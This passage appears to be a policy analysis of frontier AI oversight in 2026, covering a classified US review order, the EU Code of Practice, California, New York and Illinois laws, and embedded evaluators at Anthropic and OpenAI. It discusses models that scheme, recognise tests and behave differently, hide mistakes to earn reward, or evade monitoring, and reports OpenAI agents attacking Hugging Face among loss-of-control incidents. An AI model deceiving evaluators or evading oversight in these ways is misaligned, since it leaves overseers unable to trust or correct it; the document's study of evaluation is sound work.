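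Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) allowed that some secrecy may be unavoidable. Published test questions could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. They could also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA fears most. But these are reasons to withhold the benchmark, which Trump's order classifies, and the order does not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the material to everyone. The official asserted a right to withhold the text but did not explain why publishing it would cause harm.

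De Mooy offers a workable compromise based on export controls. For decades, the American government has published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its export rules apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a rough threshold for AI models, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and keep the tests secret. Some companies might then build models to fall just below the threshold. The government could limit this by updating the threshold, as De Mooy suggests.

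The secrecy also extends to CAISI. Administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### How voluntary the review is

Critics disagree about whether companies can refuse testing in practice. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to decline, so a voluntary system could miss the models that most need testing.

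The Center for American Progress argues that participation is voluntary "in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the same two cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system in practice.

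These events show that the government was willing to stop or slow a release, and OpenAI had good reason to notice what had happened to Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which officials had not finished in June. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its more persuasive complaint is that the government acted without published rules, so a president could favour one company or punish another and no one could prove it.

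The administration had a legal reason to call the framework voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without statutory authority, and that the order invokes none. Industry had other reasons to like the voluntary form. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes a statement from Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcoming the "voluntary and phased approach."

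For people who want binding rules, the order may still be useful preparation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark that could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order begins to build one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) presented the same possibility as a business risk, warning that companies could come to be expected to accept the review.

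### One official sets the standard and applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models have crossed it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no expert outside the process is in a position to catch the mistake. Company frameworks draw a similar objection because the developer writes a goal and then judges whether it has met it.

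The director must consult other officials, which offers some protection. But they can be overruled, and several work on national security and may share the NSA's assumptions. Having a single decision-maker is also faster and makes secrecy easier, since each additional reviewer takes time and needs access to classified material.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research and development centres assess frontier AI models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE centre for national security engineering, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.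 The Federation concedes that using these centres would add time and cost.

This would make technical errors easier to catch. It would do less for independence, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and an assessor that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to contradict one of its senior officials. Representative Lori Trahan wants a larger change and is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. In a statement that Nolan quoted, she argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

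The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on each partner's function. A bank or utility that the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a test or lacked the right contacts. NIST could publish these criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

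## The case for minimum conditions set by law

A developer can rewrite its own framework, and outsiders cannot read the one the White House uses. People who want minimum conditions in law propose published requirements that would be the same for every frontier developer. A company could do more testing than the law requires, and anyone could compare its conduct with the text.

Competition is the main reason for a law. Suppose one company gives outside evaluators four weeks with a model and its rival gives them one. The first company reaches the market three weeks later, so it has a reason to cut its testing even if both would prefer to wait. Company frameworks already allow for this pressure. OpenAI's has a clause on rival releases, and Anthropic has retreated from its promise to pause. A law that covers both companies removes the disadvantage because the rival has to wait too.

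Lawmakers also want information they can compare. When California passed its law in 2025, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

Minimum conditions set by law can be stricter than any now in force. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described "release gate" regulation, under which a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. The European Union and the American states leave that decision to the company and regulate how it tests or what it discloses.

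### When the EU Code requires outside testing

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Following the chapter does not conclusively prove compliance, and a company that declines to sign the code must still satisfy the Act by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that could shape expectations elsewhere.

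The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in a web edition, requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model for these risks. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The Code does not explain when a fee becomes financial dependence, which is a problem for small non-profits with few customers.

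A company may skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. Three conditions apply:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
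- The company knows of no other difference or reason to think the risk has materially increased.

The choice of reference model is a weak point. A company can use a model that has gone through the full assessment or one that reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. It must know a model of the second kind well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, but outsiders may never have tested it. This exemption should rarely help a company launching its most capable model, since that model will normally score higher than its predecessors. It is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions.

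A company may also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk, and justify the absence of evaluators to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

### What evaluators must receive

The Code gives external evaluators the same entitlements as the company's own testing teams:

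- They need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, raw output scores and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
- They need information about the model, such as its standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results.
- They need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results.
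- They need computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that software bugs or refusals do not make the model look weaker than it is.

Companies may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or what it returns, without express permission. This helps keep test questions out of later training data.

The Code gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an example of an appropriate testing period for "most" risks and methods. A company can offer less if it can show that its case is unusual. The period also covers designing tests and analysing results, so evaluators may have the finished model for fewer than 20 days. Even so, a company that allows only a week has to describe the resources it gave evaluators in its report to the AI Office, and officials there can challenge whether those were adequate. This check is useful because outside evaluators often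 get days rather than weeks, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

### Three grades of "appropriate"

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this standard with any of three grades of method. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as the best approach at the time. The "state of the art" goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology. "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art.

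The definition does not specify which grade applies to a given model or risk. The Code's opening recitals narrow the choice by stating that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Risks from frontier models are hard to rule out conclusively, so best practice alone should seldom be enough. For some duties the Code removes the choice. Model evaluations and elicitation must be "at least state-of-the-art", but evaluators' access and time need only be "adequate" and "appropriate".

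This weakens the minimum requirements where evaluators most need them. If every company gave outsiders one week to test, a company could argue that one week had become best practice, and the industry's own habits would set the standard meant to restrain it. The AI Office could reply that research supports longer tests, so the state of the art is higher. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the three grades to three levels of access, from querying a model to inspecting its internal workings, but the Code contains no such scale.

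### California's SB 53

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California enacted the first of them on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of third parties to assess that risk, and the risks of internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out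 without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The law lets the company choose its own approach. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company could probably comply while stating that it uses no outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any third-party involvement, all of which can go in an ordinary system card.

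SB 53 makes promises harder to break. A large developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, and it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. But it can still lower its standard, and because the law enforces its written commitments, its lawyers have a reason to advise it to promise less. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

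An earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required risk assessments and reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions and most of its wording. It is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the company "approaches" each one.

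A dedicated office within New York's Department of Financial Services also administers the law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details rather than test results, so filing it does not make release conditional on passing any test. A company that fails to follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that earlier drafts included a third-party audit, but the final Act does not.

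Illinois then adopted an audit requirement. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 with AI companies' backing, according to Governing (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law closely follows the California and New York template. Most of it takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill includes rules on access, reporting, retention and publication for these audits.

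Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Auditors would verify compliance, but they could check that a company followed its framework without testing the model. A company could pass with a weak biology test if its framework called for that test and the company ran it properly. Audits are also annual, while releases are more frequent, so a model could be released and become obsolete before an auditor looks at how the company assessed it. The EU Code, by contrast, requires outsiders to test the model itself before release, unless an exemption applies.

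The table compares the Code with the three state laws on the five disputed terms.

| Term | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for external evaluators | "At least 20 business days", as an example for most cases | Silent | Silent | Silent in the shared template; yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Access without safeguards | Version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Silent | Silent | Silent in the shared template; separate rules on auditors' access |
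| Alignment | Must assess loss of control and the model's tendencies | Framework must cover evasion of control; no set test | Same as California | Follows the shared template |
| Internal use | Risk must be acceptable before use; full assessment due before market release | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Same, but the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly | Framework must cover it; regular summaries to the state |
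| Publication | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions | Same as California | Same documents, plus rules on publishing audit results |

The publication rules differ in who receives the information. The AI Office receives an unredacted report, except where national security law requires redactions. The company normally submits the report by the time of release, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California the disclosure is public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) pointed out. Companies may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,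 public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

### Models that stay inside the company

Whether the AI Act covers a model used only in-house depends on the meaning of "placing on the market". The Act defines this as first making a model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose staff use its own model has not supplied it to anyone else, so the definition alone does not seem to cover that model.

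Recital 97 of the Act complicates this reading. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system that the provider sells or puts into service, and a company can put a system into service for its own use. The recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their obligations. Models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping are not covered.

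A company that uses an unreleased model to run a commercial service in Europe is therefore probably covered. A company that uses such a model in California only to help develop the next one has a good argument that it is not covered, although this is one of the internal uses that most concern safety researchers. The question remains open because recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves.

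The Code goes further than the Act's definition. It defines "use" to include the company's own use, and signatories may proceed with development or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and their report must describe how the model has been used, including in developing or overseeing other models. But the full assessment, with external evaluators, is due only before the model goes on the market. A signatory could use a model internally for months before that, and if it never released the model, the full assessment would never be due.

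California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so employee use does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model might circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, though a California developer can choose another reasonable schedule. Illinois also requires regular summaries (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

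These provisions cover models used only inside a company more clearly than the EU Act does. But they do not require any particular test before staff start using a model, and the public will not see the summaries. An earlier version of California's bill would have made internal-use assessments public, but legislators changed it to keep them confidential.

### Fixed rules, small developers and scarce auditors

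Opponents argue that a law will become outdated faster than legislators can amend it. Another California State Assembly analysis quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

Computing thresholds show how a fixed rule can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Code's drafters assumed that this threshold would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year. Belfield defends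 computing thresholds as a practical substitute for measuring danger directly, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

Flexible words such as "appropriate" go out of date more slowly than numbers, but they allow the same disagreement that a legal minimum was meant to settle. A sensible compromise is for the law to fix the conditions of testing, such as a minimum period for evaluators to do their work, with a procedure for exceptions, and leave the methods open.

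The current laws largely exempt small developers, so the cost to them is a weaker objection. In California, a company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. The EU Code lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the price of a frontier training run, though he assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. If cheaper methods allowed a small company to build a dangerous model, these exemptions would leave a gap. California's legislature noted that it might then need to pass further laws.

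Differing state rules could also raise costs, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. So far the three states have limited that problem by copying one another's definitions.

The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. The EU Code allows for a possible shortage by exempting companies that cannot find evaluators, but a company that dislikes outside testing has little reason to search hard. Illinois instead delayed its audit requirement, which gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A fixed start date is better because it gives auditors a reason to hire and train staff before the work arrives.

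Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do this checking. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models have a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow independence rules. Enrolment would help companies recognise qualified auditors. The risk with certification is that, if certifying bodies compete for developers' business, a lenient one could attract more of it.

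Regulators also need skilled staff. The Code's drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, recruit much faster and pay more. They pointed to UK AISI, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it has no regulation to enforce.

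## The case for independent evaluators inside the companies

Even a well-staffed regulator works mainly from the developer's reports. METR, Apollo Research and a group of researchers who study auditing want outsiders to check those reports against the company's own records. They believe a tester can judge whether a model is safe only if the tester is independent of the company and sees nearly everything its staff see. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised this kind of access in September 2026. By the end of November, their companies had let evaluators in, on quite different terms.

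### Why evaluators want to see the company's records

A tester who can only send questions to a model learns how it behaves during a test. A deceptive model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test and change its behaviour, could appear harmless to testers and act differently after release. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argued for deeper access, including white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

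Training records can also show whether training rewarded a model for misbehaving. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for finishing tasks, and the model sometimes earned the reward by hiding a mistake. An evaluator with the records could look for those cases, while one with only the finished model could find the behaviour only if it appeared again during testing.

Apollo Research accepts that developers know much more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But looking for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's aims, takes different skills from building models. An outside organisation can gather people with those skills and spread their work across several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice among developers.

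Confidentiality is another reason to let evaluators inside the companies. A developer may be unable to prove a claim publicly without releasing sensitive material, but an evaluator can examine the material and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave much the same reason, explaining that some of the company's evidence could help malicious actors and some would reveal commercially sensitive details of its computing power and training.

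Earlier outside testing gave evaluators less access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and outside groups assessed GPT-5 for risks including deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about the GPT-4 tests that ARC, which METR grew out of, would need to test the final version and fine-tune the model itself before it could reliably judge the risks. METR described its early work with companies as informal and said it did not yet have formal commitments on access.

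Better access does not fix weak methods, however. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it was very hard to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem grows when testers evaluate many models working together instead of one. Records of how staff use a model would help because they show its behaviour in ordinary work, but evaluators would still have to predict how it will behave with millions of new users.

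### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most developed version of this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's systems and practices, and its claims about safety and security. They compare this to financial auditing, in which auditors read a company's private records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on.

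Their auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, partly because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or tampering, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review.

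Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. For example, they might conclude that the version they received gave no useful help with a pathogen in their tests, but they would be taking the company's word that it was the right version.

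At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. They could judge how well the company manages its risks, including those from internal use, but a company determined to deceive them might still succeed.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything significant.

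Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers in general to start at AAL-1 and the leading few to reach AAL-2 soon. This recommendation is more modest than the slogan "employee-level access" suggests. If they are right about the two highest levels, no evaluator, however good its access, can yet assure the public that a developer is hiding nothing important.

The proposal also comes partly from people who would carry out the evaluations, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though the paper notes that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Their experience makes them well placed to know what evaluators lack, but they also have an interest in a larger role for evaluators.

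### What Anthropic gave METR

Amodei made his pledge on 12 September, in an essay that called for slowing frontier development. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, speak directly to staff, and report incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

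On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network itself).

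Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
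- Evaluators in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said in its headline that the company would be unable to silence its evaluators. This is broadly right about METR, but SecureBio needs permission to publish.

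A company can keep evidence private without redacting it, by publishing only a summary. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the Risk Report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and only summarised the results. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

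The terms come close to what Amodei promised, at least for METR. Most employees don't need to see customer data or legal advice, so withholding those hardly limits an evaluator. The exclusion of architecture is more serious. Safety staff often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and a change of architecture could move some of that reasoning into internal activity that people cannot read. METR might notice the effect in its tests without being able to identify the cause. One of Reuters' sources said more generally that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing risk.

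### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI divided the work among four organisations and, in its announcement of 16 November, called this a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz quoted at length from the announcement.

Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour and researchers who can explain them.

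METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see checkpoints, transcripts of the model's work and records from the systems that monitor the model. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of those monitoring systems.

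Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find what they miss. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

Each of these is a specific task, and the task determines the access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

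Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only after finding the gap in the system's logs or getting an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the findings. The rule reasonably keeps rumours out of the reports, but it is fair only if Apollo can get the logs, and OpenAI has several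 grounds for withholding them.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

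OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, and METR's freedom to set priorities within a major training run is valuable. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and an employee does not need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI has so far delivered well-resourced investigations, which is less than he promised. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and hoped the pilot would lead OpenAI to fulfill it.

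### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that publishes a harsh report may worry that it will not be invited back. Anthropic said in its update that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are useful but do not cover every commercial tie.

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could still lose a valuable partnership if it embarrassed Anthropic.

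A group of evaluators had addressed this kind of conflict in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. In its favour, the firm has long experience of how businesses use AI, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. No non-profit evaluator is likely to match that. The money could relieve the shortage of evaluators, but Accenture would still not be a disinterested judge of Anthropic, its business partner.

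METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept model access and free usage from developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it less dependent on developers than a fee would, though a developer could still withdraw the access that METR's research relies on. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. That protects their independence but limits the work to what donors will fund.

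Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a non-profit body, modeled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, which would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would need to give final approval to the non-profit's standards, so this remedy depends on officials as well as on the industry.

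### Control over what evaluators publish

The week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and that evaluators publish their assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR largely satisfies the last of these terms, since METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. Anthropic had also promised that embedded evaluators would speak directly to employees, but those conversations may not be private. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are further from the proposal,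 since the company must be told when an employee outside the approved group wants to talk.

Companies have secrets worth protecting, but a narrow power to redact is enough for that. A power to approve the whole report also lets the company suppress conclusions that contain no secrets. Anthropic retains that power over evaluators in its first tier. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review.

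### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Relations between staff and evaluators had become the subject of a public dispute before OpenAI signed its agreements. On 1 October, the company said it had dismissed three employees for handling sensitive information outside established procedures (AFP, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Some of the work in question involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all posted publicly about the risks of AI.

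The three researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure advanced models could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared the dismissals had discouraged other staff from speaking freely.

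OpenAI rejected this account in a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

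Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But in both accounts, the matter involved contact with an outside evaluator, and this alone could make other employees cautious. An engineer who has seen something worrying will want to know in advance what they may tell METR or Apollo. OpenAI's list of people authorised to talk gives them some protection, but it gives everyone else a reason to stay silent. The employees with the most damaging information may be people OpenAI did not think to approve.

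### Whether six people are enough

The agreements with METR and Apollo each provide for a team of six. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and said nobody would review the rest. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

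Krell is right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counted the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If each incident took one evaluator a week to investigate, a team of six would need more than 13 weeks. That would use up most of Apollo's four months before anyone had examined a training run.

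The objection is weaker for narrower questions. Apollo has 24 person-months for four claims, or about six months of one person's work on each. That is enough for a serious study of whether a particular training run rewarded deception. The same effort would provide much weaker support for the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because a single missed case would make that claim false. Software can search many more records than people can read, but the evaluators would then need to know how often it misses what they are looking for.

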